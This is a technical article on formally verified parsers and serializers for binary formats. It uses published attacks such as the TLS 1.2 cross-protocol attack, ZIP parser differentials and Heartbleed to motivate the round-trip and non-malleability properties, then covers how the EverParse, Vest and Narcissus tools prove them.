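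Giving each signature a single encoding would not remove every source of malleability. Decker and Wattenhofer list nine sources, and some have nothing to do with parsing. In Bitcoin's signature scheme, if (r, s) is a valid signature, so is (r, −s), which anyone can compute without the private key. These are two different signatures, each with its own encoding, so Bitcoin needs an extra rule that allows only one of them.

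### Reading one key exchange as another

TLS up to version 1.2 had the opposite problem, because the same signed bytes could be read in two ways. At the start of a connection, the client and server choose a method for agreeing on a secret key. The server then sends its parameters for that method in a message called ServerKeyExchange. It signs a random value from the client, a random value from the server, and the parameters. The parameters belong either to plain Diffie–Hellman key exchange or to its elliptic-curve variant, but no tag distinguishes the two, so the client reads them according to the method it thinks it has negotiated.

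*A cross-protocol attack on the TLS protocol* (2012) describes how someone between the two can exploit this:

1. The attacker negotiates plain Diffie–Hellman with the client and the elliptic-curve method with the real server, passing on the client's random value.
2. The server signs elliptic-curve parameters, including a full description of the curve.
3. The attacker forwards them. The client finds a valid signature and reads the bytes as plain Diffie–Hellman parameters.
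4. If the misread numbers happen to be valid but weak, the attacker can compute the secret key and impersonate the server.

For the last step, the attacker has to collect about 2^40 signed sets of parameters, roughly a trillion, and each signature is useful only during the handshake whose random value it covers. An attack on a particular client is therefore unlikely to succeed, though an attacker who will accept any one of many sessions has better odds. Popular open-source servers were safe because they typically did not support sending a full curve description.

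A tag for the method would not have removed every ambiguity. *Preventing TLS cross-protocol attacks* (Mavrogiannopoulos, 2012) points out that the elliptic-curve method alone has different parameter formats for named and arbitrary curves, and proposes signing algorithm identifiers together with all earlier messages. A later version of the proposal, *Preventing cross-protocol attacks on the TLS protocol* (Mavrogiannopoulos and Preneel, 2012), expired in 2013, but TLS 1.3 signs a transcript of the handshake.

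### Format confusion

*Comparse* (Wallez, Protzenko and Bhargavan, 2023) calls such cases format confusion attacks, in which an attacker takes bytes that one part of a protocol has signed, encrypted or authenticated and passes them off as a different message. Suppose the sensor's maker adds a command format in which 1 means "set the alarm threshold" and is followed by a length and a payload. If the same key signs readings and commands, a signed reading of 21.5 degrees is also a signed command to set the threshold to 21.5. Both formats can round-trip perfectly, so a grader who checks them separately will miss the problem.

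Wallez and colleagues list cases of this flaw in the messaging protocols Threema and Matrix and in a draft of Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a standard for encrypted group chats. Careful implementation can't fix the flaw, because it is in the protocol.

The remedy Wallez and colleagues propose is that all messages signed with one key must belong to a single format. That format must be unambiguous, give each message one encoding, and be self-contained, meaning that a reader needs no information from outside the bytes. The TLS 1.2 signature format is not self-contained, and they could prove the other two properties only when the parser knew the key exchange method.

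The rule lets a security guarantee for bytes extend to messages. A secure signature scheme ensures that an attacker who can request signatures on any byte strings still can't sign a new one. Suppose the attacker requests signatures on messages m₁, …, mₖ and then produces a valid signature on the bytes s(x) of a new message x. If s(x) = s(mᵢ) for some i, then x = mᵢ because the format is unambiguous, so x was not new. Otherwise s(x) is a new byte string, and the attacker has broken the signature scheme. The argument fails if the signer also uses the key for messages encoded with another serializer t, since s(x) might then equal t(m) for some message m of the other kind.

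Comparse is a library for the proof assistant F* that builds formats from smaller ones and proves both round trips for each. Wallez and colleagues applied it to three large protocols, including Compact TLS (cTLS), a proposed version of TLS 1.3 with shorter messages:

| Protocol | Formats | Lines of format description in the standard | Lines of F* | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | 51 | 311 | 452 | 3 min 15 s |
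| MLS | 82 | 482 | 624 | 2 min 45 s |
| cTLS | 30 | 623 | 608 | 2 min 45 s |

A proof shows that the signature formats of TLS 1.2 and 1.3 don't overlap, so a server can safely support both versions. Earlier security proofs of TLS 1.3 had assumed that messages were unambiguous. Proving round trips between TLS 1.3 and cTLS revealed a gap that the designers of cTLS had apparently missed. Compression drops some length fields, so a valid compressed message can contain an element too long for TLS 1.3.

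### Fifty ZIP parsers

Format confusion can also arise without cryptography, when two programs read the same file differently. A ZIP archive names each file twice, in a header before the file's data and in a directory at the end of the archive. If the two differ, a mail scanner that uses one may find a harmless document, while the recipient's program uses the other and extracts malware.

*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests 50 ZIP parsers in 19 programming languages for such disagreements. Its fuzzer, *ZipDiff*, generates ZIP files, runs all 50 parsers on each file in separate containers, and compares the extracted files. Unlike the comparison of UPER parsers with VUPER, this method needs no reference parser, but it can't determine which parser is right.

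The researchers sorted the disagreements into 14 types, ten of them new, and built sample files of each. According to the appendix to *My ZIP isn't your ZIP*, 1,221 of the 1,225 pairs of parsers disagreed on at least one type. A disagreement is dangerous only when two programs with different parsers handle the same file, and You and colleagues demonstrated five such situations. For example, they bypassed email security gateways and altered signed Java archives that still passed the signature check of Spring Boot, a Java framework. Go, LibreOffice and Spring Boot each received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

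Round-trip testing each parser separately would not have prevented this. The ZIP specification is too imprecise to settle all the differences, and strict parsers would reject some existing files. Alpha-Omega (2025), a project that funds open-source security work, notes that developers often keep supporting archive formats' features, and even their bugs, for compatibility.

### Why Heartbleed is different

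Heartbleed also started with a malformed message, but the bug was in how the program handled memory. In TLS's heartbeat extension, one side sends a payload and the other returns a copy to show that the connection is still alive. The message contains a type, a two-byte payload length, the payload, and at least 16 bytes of padding. An attacker could send a tiny payload with a stated length of 16,000 bytes. OpenSSL then copied 16,000 bytes from memory, starting at the payload, and sent them back, along with any secrets they contained.

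The format made this mistake easier because it has no length field for the padding. The receiver has to work out that length from the size of the enclosing TLS record, a dependency that EverParse's notation can't express. Ramananandro and colleagues think the usual TLS pattern, with a separate length in front of the payload and the padding, would likely have averted the disaster.

Round-trip properties describe a parser as a mathematical function whose result depends only on its input, but OpenSSL's result also depended on neighbouring memory. A test that serializes heartbeat messages and parses them again would miss the bug, because the serializer always writes the correct length. C code can return the right value for every input and still read or write outside its buffer, so EverParse needs a separate proof of memory safety. A memory-safe language also prevents such reads, but it does not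 make parsers agree. Go and Java are both memory-safe, yet You and colleagues found exploitable ZIP bugs in both.

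## How are the properties proved once and reused for every format?

Tools that prove round trips for hundreds of formats rely on parser combinators, which are functions that build a larger parser from smaller ones. Given a parser for a kind byte and a parser for a payload, a pair combinator returns a parser that runs one after the other. Functional programmers had used combinators for decades when, in 2019, Ramananandro and colleagues built LowParse, the library at the core of EverParse. They attached to each combinator a theorem that if the smaller parsers have certain properties, so does the larger one. These theorems only have to be proved once. For each new format, the proof assistant just checks that the pieces meet the theorems' conditions.

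### Why concatenation needs a condition

Most binary formats put encodings side by side, and this can go wrong even if each encoding is fine alone. The Narcissus paper has an example with the four suits of playing cards, written in bits:

| Suit | Code |
|---|---|
| clubs | 11 |
| diamonds | 0 |
| hearts | 1 |
| spades | 10 |

The codes are all different, so a message with a single suit is unambiguous. But the two-suit message 110 could mean either clubs and diamonds (11, 0) or hearts and spades (1, 10).

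The cause is that the code for hearts is also the beginning of the codes for clubs and spades. To exclude this, LowParse uses the strong prefix property: a parser that succeeds after consuming some bytes gives the same result whatever bytes follow them. In the notation used above, where p(b) = (n, v) means that p consumes n bytes of b and returns v, this is

```
if p(b) = (n, v), then p(b') = (n, v) for every b' with b'[..n] = b[..n]
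```

No correct parser for the four suits has the strong prefix property (counting bits instead of bytes). A correct parser must return hearts for the input 1, so with this property it would also return hearts for 10, which should be spades. Using the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 would solve the problem, and so would using 0, 10, 110 and 111.

Now take two parsers p₁ and p₂ that satisfy the value round trip with serializers s₁ and s₂, and suppose that p₁ has the strong prefix property. The serializer for pairs writes s₁(v₁) followed by s₂(v₂). The value round trip for pairs then takes three steps:

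1. Given s₁(v₁) alone, p₁ returns v₁ and consumes all of it, by its own round trip.
2. By the strong prefix property, p₁ does the same when s₂(v₂) follows.
3. So p₂ starts exactly where s₂(v₂) starts, and returns v₂.

The proof uses the property only for p₁, so a field that extends to the end of the input can still come last.

The byte round trip for pairs doesn't need the property. If p₁ consumes some bytes and p₂ consumes the next ones, then s₁ and s₂ reproduce those bytes, and joining their outputs gives back everything that was consumed. A suit parser that always takes the longest possible code would therefore pass every byte round-trip test on pairs of suits, even though it turns hearts and spades into clubs and diamonds.

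Vest uses a weaker condition, which it calls prefix security, that appending bytes to an accepted input must not change the result. By itself, this would allow a parser to peek at the byte after the ones it consumes. But together with the two round trips, it implies the strong prefix property. If p(b) = (n, v), the byte round trip gives s(v) = b[..n]. The value round trip then guarantees that p accepts b[..n] alone, so by prefix security, appending other bytes doesn't change the result.

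### The main combinators and their conditions

The following table lists LowParse's main combinators and the conditions for getting both a non-malleable parser and a correct serializer from each. In the table, p and q are the smaller parsers.

| Combinator | What the parser does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| pair | runs p, then q on the remaining bytes | p has the strong prefix property |
| map | runs p and applies a function f to the result | f is one-to-one, and its inverse is available to the serializer |
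| filter | runs p and rejects results that fail a test | valid values must pass the test |
| dependent sequencing | runs p, then uses its result x to choose the next parser q[x] | p has the strong prefix property, and the final value determines x |
| tagged union | does the same, with x as the tag of the final value | p has the strong prefix property, and q[x] returns only values with tag x |
| list | runs p repeatedly until the input ends | p has the strong prefix property and consumes at least one byte each time |
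| truncation | runs p on the next n bytes only | valid values must serialize to exactly n bytes |
| length-prefixed data | reads a length n, then runs p on the next n bytes | the length of every valid value lies within fixed bounds |

Map turns raw bytes into more useful values. For example, it can read a pair of bytes (x, y) as a 16-bit little-endian number by computing x + 256y. This function is one-to-one because every number from 0 to 65,535 has exactly one quotient and remainder when divided by 256. Rounding temperatures to whole degrees is not one-to-one, because 21.6 and 21.7 would both become 22, and 22 would then have several encodings.

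When an earlier field determines how to read a later one, a format needs dependent sequencing, which runs a parser p and then a parser q[x] chosen by p's result x. To keep the combination non-malleable, there is an extra condition that if q[x₁] and q[x₂] return the same value, then x₁ = x₂. Ramananandro and colleagues explain this condition with a counterexample in which p reads one byte, and q[x] consumes nothing and returns 0 for every x. Both are non-malleable, but their combination accepts all 256 one-byte strings and returns 0 for each of them, which is the same problem as the ignored padding byte.

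Even then, LowParse has no general serializer for dependent sequencing. The serializer would have to recover x from the final value, and the condition only guarantees at most one candidate. Tagged unions solve this by requiring a function f that computes the tag of any value. The parser q[x] may only return values v with f(v) = x. So if q[x₁] and q[x₂] both return v, then x₁ = f(v) = x₂, and the condition holds automatically. The serializer writes f(v) and then the rest of v in the layout for that tag.

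Length-prefixed data is a tagged union whose tag is the length n of the serialized payload. The serializer computes n, so the value contains no separate length that could contradict the payload. The payload parser receives input truncated to the next n bytes and must consume them all, so later bytes can't affect it. Truncation therefore makes length-prefixing work for any payload, even a list, whose parser lacks the strong prefix property because extra bytes at the end would become extra elements.

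### Building the sensor format

In slightly simplified notation, the sensor format needs three definitions:

```
kind    = enum(read_byte, temperature = 1, humidity = 2)
payload = length_prefixed(list(read_byte), 0, 255)
reading = map(pair(kind, payload), (k, d) -> {kind = k, payload = d})
```

The enum combinator is a filter followed by a map. The filter rejects any byte other than 1 or 2, and the map replaces the number with its name. On the bytes 1, 2, 0, 215, `kind` consumes the 1 and returns temperature. Then `payload` reads the length 2 and runs the list parser on 0, 215, and another map turns the two results into a record.

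The library's theorems cover everything except a few conditions about this particular format:

- Each name and each number occurs only once in the enumeration. Two numbers for temperature would give it two encodings, and one number for both kinds would make the format ambiguous.
- The list parser's element, `read_byte`, always consumes at least one byte.
- The bounds 0 and 255 fit into the length field, which LowParse makes one byte wide for this maximum.
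- The parser `kind` has the strong prefix property, which it inherits from `read_byte`.
- Turning a pair into a record with two fields is one-to-one.

None of these conditions refers to an individual reading. LowParse attaches metadata to every parser, including the smallest and largest number of bytes it may consume and whether it has the strong prefix property. A kind takes exactly one byte and a payload takes 1 to 256, so a reading takes 2 to 257. F* uses this metadata to check the conditions.

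### An untrusted compiler

EverParse includes a compiler, QuackyDucky, so that programmers don't have to write combinators by hand. Its input resembles the notation of the TLS standards. The sensor format would need only its two declarations in that notation, because QuackyDucky treats an enumeration as closed unless the author marks it as open. For every type, QuackyDucky generates an F* data type, specifications of the parser and serializer, a high-level implementation, and a low-level implementation that becomes C code.

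QuackyDucky has no correctness proof, but the security properties don't require one because F* checks every module QuackyDucky generates. For example, if a bug made QuackyDucky put a parser without the strong prefix property first in a pair, F* would reject the module.

F* can't check whether the generated specification means what the description's author intended, because nobody has formalized the meaning of QuackyDucky's input language. If the author or the compiler swapped the numbers of the two sensor kinds, all the conditions above would still hold. Ramananandro and colleagues accept this risk. They think the worst a wrong description can do is make the generated messages incompatible with correct implementations, and they rely on interoperability tests to find such mistakes. Those tests must also compare the values, because a program with the swapped kinds would accept every message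 from a real sensor.

### From a mathematical parser to C

The parser specification exists only for the proofs, and F* erases it before generating C. The C code avoids building lists and records and works directly on the bytes in memory, using several kinds of function:

- A validator checks a message and returns the position where it ends, or an error code.
- An accessor takes a valid message and computes the position of one of its fields.
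- A reader returns the value of a simple field, such as a number.

The theorem for a validator relates it to a parser specification p. If the caller passes a live buffer and its true length, the validator leaves memory unchanged, succeeds exactly when p succeeds on the bytes from the starting position, and returns the position after the last byte that p consumes. The C code is therefore neither more lenient nor stricter than p. F* also requires a proof that every memory access stays within the buffer.

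Accessors and readers require valid input, so they can skip checks the validator has already made. Ramananandro and colleagues illustrate this by counting the cipher suites in a ClientHello, the message that opens a TLS connection. The high-level version parses the whole message into a record, building four lists. The low-level version validates the message, skips 34 bytes for the first two fields, skips the session identifier using its one-byte length, and reads the two-byte length of the cipher suite list. Each suite takes two bytes, so the number of suites is half that length.

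Combinators are functions that take and return other functions, which C handles poorly, so F* expands them before it generates C. For example, a lookup in an enumeration's list of values becomes a chain of comparisons, which many C compilers turn into an efficient switch.

Low-level serialization is more awkward, because a length comes before its data but usually isn't known until the data has been written. The program leaves a gap, writes the data, and then calls a function that computes the length and fills it in. Application code has to write the fields in the right order and include proofs about their positions.

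### What remains to be trusted

EverParse's trusted base contains the F* proof assistant, the automatic theorem prover Z3 to which F* sends its proof obligations, the KReMLin compiler from F* to C, and the C compiler. This is much more code than the few thousand lines of Lean's kernel. Ramananandro and colleagues compare EverParse's trusted base to that of verified programs in Rocq, where users also have to trust the translation to OCaml and OCaml's compiler and runtime. KReMLin has pen-and-paper proofs about a model of part of the compiler. Users can replace an ordinary C compiler with CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof, but in the Bitcoin benchmark the resulting code was 42% slower than code compiled by GCC and Clang with optimizations.

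LowParse is outside the trusted base because F* checks its proofs. Non-malleability is a property of the specification, so machine code that computes the function it specifies is also non-malleable and needs no separate argument.

Because some of these compilers have no proof, the researchers also fuzzed the compiled Bitcoin validator. They found no bugs in 21.7 million inputs over about 25 days of running time. The proofs don't cover timing either. The generated code branches on values from the input, so its running time can leak information about confidential messages.

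### EverParse's measurements in 2019

The largest application in the 2019 paper is the message format of TLS versions 1.0 to 1.3, with 293 data types. The others are Bitcoin blocks and the ASN.1 part of PKCS #1 signatures.

| Format | Lines of description | Lines of generated F* | Verification time | Lines of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | 1,601 | 69,534 | 46 min | 192,229 |
| Bitcoin blocks | 31 | 1,925 | 1 min 56 s | 1,344 |
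| PKCS #1 | 117 | 4,452 | 2 min 14 s | 3,368 |

LowParse contains all the difficult proofs. It has 32,210 lines and takes about three minutes to verify. Checking the conditions for the TLS types takes much longer in total, at about nine seconds per type. Reuse mainly saves human effort, since the computer still has to check every composition.

Some formats also need new combinators. Bitcoin encodes many lengths as integers of 1, 3, 5 or 9 bytes, and its documentation doesn't make clear whether a sender must choose the shortest form. Ramananandro and colleagues found that Bitcoin Core enforces the shortest form, and added a combinator with the same restriction. They left out Segregated Witness, an extension that changes the block structure depending on a length, because it would have needed a very specialised combinator.

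Bitcoin also prefixes a list with its number of elements instead of its length in bytes. The description therefore allowed blocks of more than 2^320 bytes, which overflowed the integers QuackyDucky used to calculate lengths. The researchers had to set tighter limits, such as at most 1,000 inputs per transaction. They derived that limit from Bitcoin's rules for "standard" transactions, so the generated parser could reject an unusual transaction that the network accepts. The proof of completeness doesn't rule this out, because it covers only values within the description's limits. As a check, the researchers ran the validator on 10,001 real blocks, and it accepted them all.

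On these blocks, the validator processed about 4,460 MiB per second, roughly 30 times the 149 MiB per second of Bitcoin Core's own code. The comparison favors EverParse because the validator only checks the bytes, while Bitcoin Core also builds objects that a program can use. The researchers say the benchmark doesn't represent real use because it leaves out the time needed to read the contents afterwards.

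Tests within larger programs show smaller gains. In mbedTLS, EverParse's code for encoding the signature payload was more than four times faster than the original, but signature verification stayed at 79,000 operations per second because RSA arithmetic takes up nearly all of the verification time. In miTLS, an F* implementation of TLS, the high-level parsers raised throughput from 49.8 to 53.3 web requests per second.

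Switching miTLS to the generated types took considerable work, with more than 200 types updated or renamed and about 2,900 lines added and 3,300 deleted in 38 files. The old parsing code contained many assumptions and incomplete proofs. Some of the proofs had been complete for earlier drafts of TLS 1.3 but had not been updated when the format changed. With EverParse, such a change needs only a few edits to the format description.

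### PulseParse and recursive formats

In 2025, Ramananandro and colleagues published PulseParse, a library that reuses many of EverParse's specification combinators and their proofs of non-malleability. The main change is that its proofs about low-level code use separation logic, a logic for reasoning about which part of a program may use which part of memory.

In EverParse, the accessor for pairs returns a position in a buffer, and the application's proofs have to keep track of such positions. In PulseParse, the application starts with ownership of an array that contains a serialized pair. The accessor exchanges this for ownership of two separate pieces, one for each half of the pair, plus a guarantee that giving both back restores ownership of the original array. The accessor's specification doesn't involve positions. Serialization is also easier, because an application can fill in an ordinary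 data structure in any order, and PulseParse then writes it out as a whole.

PulseParse also supports some recursive formats, in which values can contain values of the same type. The obvious parser for such a format calls itself for every nested value, and each call uses some of the stack, a limited area of memory. An attacker can therefore crash the parser with a message that contains thousands of nested lists. PulseParse's validator avoids such crashes for formats in which every item is a header followed only by its child items, and the header determines how many there are. JSON arrays don't qualify, because the opening bracket doesn't give the number of elements and a closing bracket follows the last one.

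The validator keeps a single counter of items it still expects. The counter starts at 1. At each header, the validator subtracts 1 for the item itself and adds the number of its children. The message is complete when the counter reaches 0. For the nested list [[1, 2], 3], this gives:

| Header | Children | Items still expected |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1 |
| outer list | 2 | 2 |
| inner list | 2 | 3 |
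| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The specification is still an ordinary recursive parser. Ramananandro and colleagues prove that it has the strong prefix property if the header parser does, and that it is non-malleable if the header parser is and the function that assembles an item from its header and children is one-to-one. They then prove that the loop with the counter accepts exactly the same inputs as the recursive parser. The bound on stack space is not part of the formal proof, because their logic can't express it. It follows from the observation that the code contains loops but no recursive functions.

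### EverCBOR

The main application of this method is EverCBOR, a verified library for CBOR. CBOR is an internet standard for encoding data similar to JSON in binary, and it lets senders encode the same data in different ways. The number 5 can take one, two, three, five or nine bytes, and a map, a collection of keys with values, can list its entries in any order. For uses such as signatures, the standard defines a deterministic encoding, which requires the shortest form of every integer and sorts map entries by the bytes of their keys.

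Ramananandro and colleagues were the first to prove that this encoding is non-malleable. They began with a parser for "raw" CBOR, whose values record how many bytes the sender used for each integer and the order of the map entries. Because the value keeps these choices, different bytes always give different values. Next, they kept only the raw values with integers in their shortest form and sorted maps, and proved that two such values with the same meaning are equal. Finally, they proved that every valid raw value has an equivalent in this restricted form, so the deterministic encoding covers all the data their model of CBOR can express. The model leaves out floating-point numbers, which F* did not support.

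EverCBOR is available in C and Rust, and programmers can use it without writing proofs. Rust callers have no preconditions, while C callers must pass valid pointers and correct array lengths. The trusted base also includes the formal model of CBOR, which the researchers wrote from their reading of the standard.

On 24 processor cores, PulseParse takes 6 minutes to verify and EverCBOR takes 10. The researchers measured speed partly through EverCDDL, a generator that builds parsers for particular CBOR schemas on top of EverCBOR, and compared it with two unverified libraries:

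| Task | EverCBOR and EverCDDL | QCBOR | TinyCBOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| validate and parse a record of eight integers | 3.33 µs | 1.91 µs | 3.78 µs |
| serialize the record | 0.57 µs | 0.23 µs | 0.29 µs |
| look up a key in a map of 8,000 entries | 138 µs | 282 µs | 306 µs |
| parse 100 million integers in nested arrays, after validation | 4.92 s | 2.91 s | 2.68 s |
| serialize the nested arrays | 2.06 s | 0.75 s | 1.23 s |

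The verified code serializes more slowly than the other libraries, partly because it has to produce the deterministic encoding. That encoding also makes key lookup faster. After validation, the library can rely on the keys being in order and having only one encoding each, so it compares raw bytes and stops once it passes the place where the key would be. The other libraries have to decode the keys during lookup.

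For signed messages, these differences hardly matter. In a test with COSE, a standard for signing CBOR data, parsing a signed message took 2.4 µs, while checking the signature with OpenSSL took nearly 100 µs.

### Vest and verified Rust

Cai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vest*, apply the combinator approach to Rust. Programmers write a description, and Vest generates Rust code, specifications and proofs, which the verification tool Verus then checks. One example from Cai and colleagues is close to the sensor format, but has a two-byte length and a payload whose layout depends on the tag:

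```
msg = {
  tag: u8,
  len: u16,
  val: [u8; len] >>= choose (tag) {
    1 => msg1,
    2 => msg2,
  },
}
```

Vest translates this into a pair combinator for `tag` and `len`, inside another pair whose second half depends on both. Vest's pairs keep the results of both halves, so the earlier counterexample can't occur. Reading a byte x and then returning 0 gives the pair (x, 0), from which the serializer can recover x. But a program that serializes a message has to supply a length that matches the payload.

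In LowParse, parsers and serializers have separate combinators, and proofs are separate functions. A Vest combinator contains the parser, the serializer and the proofs of both round trips, so composing combinators composes all of these at once. Vest has 10 primitive and 9 higher-order combinators.

Besides the round trips and prefix security, Vest tracks whether a combinator is productive, meaning that it consumes at least one byte whenever it succeeds. A combinator that repeats another until the input ends requires the repeated one to be productive. Otherwise, lists of three and five empty items would both serialize to nothing, and parsing could not recover which list was written. Optional fields have a similar problem, since a present but empty field would look the same as an absent one.

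Vest also has a combinator for choices without a tag, which tries one parser and, if that fails, a second. The two must be disjoint, meaning that there is no input both parsers accept. Otherwise the parser might read a serialized value of the second type as one of the first. In the example above, the choice is safe because `tag` can't be 1 and 2 at once.

The slides by Cai and colleagues also list memory safety and the absence of integer overflows, infinite loops and panics (Rust's way of aborting after an unexpected error) among the guarantees. Cai and colleagues describe Vest as the first such framework to resist "basic digital side-channel attacks", in which an attacker learns secrets from observable behaviour such as running time. EverParse had left this for future work. Such protection has natural limits because a sensor parser needs the length byte to find the end of the message, though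 it never has to examine the payload.

Cai and colleagues tested Vest on 1,000 Bitcoin blocks sampled from the whole chain, TLS handshakes with the 100 most visited domains, and 30 programs in WebAssembly, a binary format for code that runs in browsers. They report that it was as fast as or faster than established Rust libraries for each format. Their test is fairer than EverParse's Bitcoin benchmark in one respect, because it covers both parsing and serializing.

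Vest's generated code verifies within seconds. The Vest researchers say EverParse's takes several hours, which is why they left it out of their published test package. Ramananandro and colleagues reported a much shorter time of 46 minutes for TLS in 2019, and Vest's TLS example covers only the handshake messages of version 1.3. Seconds would still be a large improvement over 46 minutes for programmers who want to recheck their code after every change.

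Two other verified projects already use Vest: a validator for the certificates that identify websites and a compiler for security protocols. In 2025, Vest did not support recursive formats, so it could not express CBOR. Cai and colleagues also listed formats with fields smaller than a byte as work in progress. A year later, VUPER handled such fields for one family of formats. Zhou and colleagues first verified combinators for ASN.1's primitive types, then for structures such as SEQUENCE (ASN.1's name for a record), and finally wrote a compiler that assembles these combinators from an ASN.1 definition.

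## What should be required when a format allows several encodings of one value?

LowParse and Vest build parsers that accept only one encoding of each value. Many widely used formats let the sender choose among several encodings, so such a parser would reject correct messages.

### Formats that leave the sender a choice

Protocol Buffers, a format from Google for exchanging data between programs, gives senders an unusual amount of freedom. A message is a series of fields, each with a number in front that identifies it. Ye and Delaware (2019), in *A Verified Protocol Buffer Compiler*, use the example of a timestamp with seconds in field 1 and nanoseconds in field 2. By their rules, 1 second and 10 nanoseconds can look like any of these, in base 16:

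| Bytes | What the sender did |
|---|---|
| 08 01 10 0A | wrote the fields in order |
| 10 0A 08 01 | wrote them in reverse order |
| 08 02 08 01 10 0A | wrote the seconds twice, and only the last value counts |
| 08 01 10 0A 18 05 | added a field 3 that the receiver doesn't know |

Here 08 marks field 1, 10 marks field 2 and 18 marks field 3. Senders can also omit fields set to their default value, or split a list into pieces with other fields in between. Since a field may occur any number of times, every message has infinitely many encodings.

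This freedom lets a program update a field by appending a few bytes to a finished message, and lets an old program read messages from a newer one by skipping the fields it doesn't know. The order of fields is left open to allow optimizations. Protobuf's *Proto Serialization Is Not Canonical* says the developers want to scramble it in some configurations so that nobody relies on it.

The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, lets senders shorten repeated names. A name is normally written as a series of labels, each preceded by a length byte, with a zero byte at the end, so example.com takes 13 bytes. If the same name already occurs at byte 12 of the message, the sender can write the two bytes C0 0C instead. The top two bits mark a pointer, and the other 14 give the position. As the IETF's *Common implementation anti-patterns related to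 Domain Name System (DNS) resource record (RR)* explains, a name may also start with labels and end with a pointer. For example, www.example.com can be written as the label www followed by a pointer to example.com. The DNS standard, reproduced in *Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia*, doesn't require programs to send pointers but does require them to understand any they receive.

Other formats reserve bits for future use. The 1981 standard for TCP, one of the internet's main transport protocols, reserves six bits in every header with the note "Must be zero". Later standards gave three of these bits a meaning, so a receiver that enforced the 1981 wording would discard packets from newer systems that use them. Scheffenegger (2014), in *RFC Errata*, proposed changing the old wording to "SHOULD be zero", but Martin Stiemerling rejected the change.

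Ramananandro and colleagues report that many TLS implementations make this mistake with enumerations by rejecting unknown numbers. Google therefore introduced GREASE, which makes its Chrome browser put random undefined numbers into its messages. A server that rejects unknown numbers then fails as soon as somebody visits it with Chrome, rather than years later when a new version of the protocol uses those numbers.

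### Too strong and too weak

The byte round trip is the wrong requirement for formats like these. A serializer s returns one encoding for each value, so s(p(b)) = b can hold for only one encoding of each value. If s writes timestamps as in the first row of the table, a parser that satisfies the byte round trip must reject the other three rows, even though they are correct.

The value round trip alone is too weak a requirement, because it covers only strings that s produces. A parser could pass while rejecting the other three rows, or while reading the second row as 10 seconds and 1 nanosecond. The parser should correctly decode every encoding that any correct sender may send. No statement about one serializer can express that, so the specification itself has to define the permitted encodings.

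### Formats as relations

Narcissus starts from a relation for this reason. Delaware and colleagues define a format as a set F of quadruples (v, σ, b, σ'), where b is a valid encoding of v in state σ, and σ' is the state afterwards. Pairs (v, b), as used above for relabelled formats, would not be enough for DNS, because the bytes C0 0C can stand for any name, depending on what came earlier in the message.

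In the DNS case, a serializer has to remember the position of every name it has written, so that it can point to it. The parser needs the reverse, which is the name at each position. The definitions let the two store different things and use a relation σ ≈ τ, which holds when a format state σ and a parser state τ agree. Delaware and colleagues speak of encoders and decoders. In the vocabulary used here, their Definitions 2.1 and 2.2 are:

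```
correct serializer:
  if s(v, σ) = (b, σ'), then (v, σ, b, σ') is in F
  if s(v, σ) = ⊥, then F has no (v, σ, b', σ') for any b' and σ'

correct parser, whenever σ ≈ τ:
  if (v, σ, b, σ') is in F, then p(b, τ) = (v, τ') for some τ' with σ' ≈ τ'
  if p(b, τ) = (v, τ'), then (v, σ, b, σ') is in F for some σ' with σ' ≈ τ'
```

A serializer may pick any permitted encoding, but it may report an error only for a value that has none, such as a domain name with two dots in a row. This rules out a serializer that always fails, which VUPER's value round trip allows. The parser must recover each value from all of its permitted encodings and reject every string that is not a permitted encoding of any value.

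Two theorems connect a correct serializer s with a correct parser p for the same format. Theorem 2.3 is the value round trip: if s returns b for v, then p returns v for b. The proof is the same as for a plain set of pairs.

Theorem 2.4 replaces the byte round trip. If p returns v for some string b, then s succeeds on v, though it may return a different string b'. Because p accepted b, v has at least one permitted encoding, so s must not report an error. If b is the only encoding of v in that state, then b' = b and the byte round trip holds again.

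No correct parser exists if F links one byte string, in the same state, to two values, because the parser would have to return both. The suit codes from the last section have this problem when they encode pairs of playing cards. Context can remove the ambiguity. If an earlier bit gave the colour of each suit, the parser would only have to distinguish 11 from 10 for black cards and 0 from 1 for red ones. Narcissus is built to use such context, and much of its machinery carries facts from earlier fields to later ones.

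### A sensor message with unused bits

The sensor in the Narcissus paper sends an 8-bit station number and a 16-bit measurement. To align the measurement, the designers put eight bits between the two and reserve them for future use:

```
format_word ∘ stationID
++ format_unused_word 8
++ format_word ∘ data
```

The operator `++` puts one encoding after another, and `∘` selects the field to encode. The middle line relates every message to all 256 possible bytes, so if station 7 measures 215, F contains 07 00 00 D7, 07 01 00 D7 and so on up to 07 FF 00 D7.

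Narcissus uses these lines to generate a serializer that always writes 00 and a parser that skips the byte. A serializer that always wrote FF would be just as correct. A program that parses 07 FF 00 D7 and serializes the result will send 07 00 00 D7, which Theorem 2.4 permits.

A parser can accept several encodings of one value and still be strict about the rest of the message. When Delaware and colleagues add a fixed version number, 07 E2, to a format, the generated parser rejects any message with other bytes in that place. If a format includes the same value twice, the parser checks that the two copies agree.

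### How Narcissus derives a parser

Narcissus derives a parser by searching for a proof. It runs inside Rocq and has a library of rules. Each rule is a proved theorem about combinators like those of LowParse, with its own side conditions. Given a format, Narcissus looks for a rule whose conclusion matches, tries to prove the side conditions, and continues with the smaller formats. When the search has finished, the rules it used give both a parser and a proof that the parser is correct.

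What makes this work for real protocols is that the search collects facts about the unknown message m as it goes. Suppose the sensor sends a list of 16-bit measurements, with their number in one byte:

| Part of the format | What the parser reads | Fact about m |
|---|---|---|
| station number | i | m has station number i |
| length of the list | n | the list in m has n elements |
| version number | 07 E2 | none |
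| list | n measurements, l | the list in m is l |
| nothing left | | m is the message with station i and list l |

The rule for lists applies only when the number of elements is already known. Without the length byte, only the station number is known when the search reaches the list. The search stops there and shows the user the unproved goal, which is to find one number that equals the length of the list in every message with that station number. The goal can't be proved because messages with the same station number can have lists of different lengths.

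Adding a length byte moves the problem to an earlier row, because one byte can't hold the length of every list. The rule for numbers therefore has the side condition that the length is below 2^8, which the format doesn't imply. The search succeeds once the user adds this limit as an invariant, a condition on the messages that programs may serialize. The serializer printed in the paper doesn't check the limit and would still truncate the length of a longer list, so the calling program has to satisfy the invariant.

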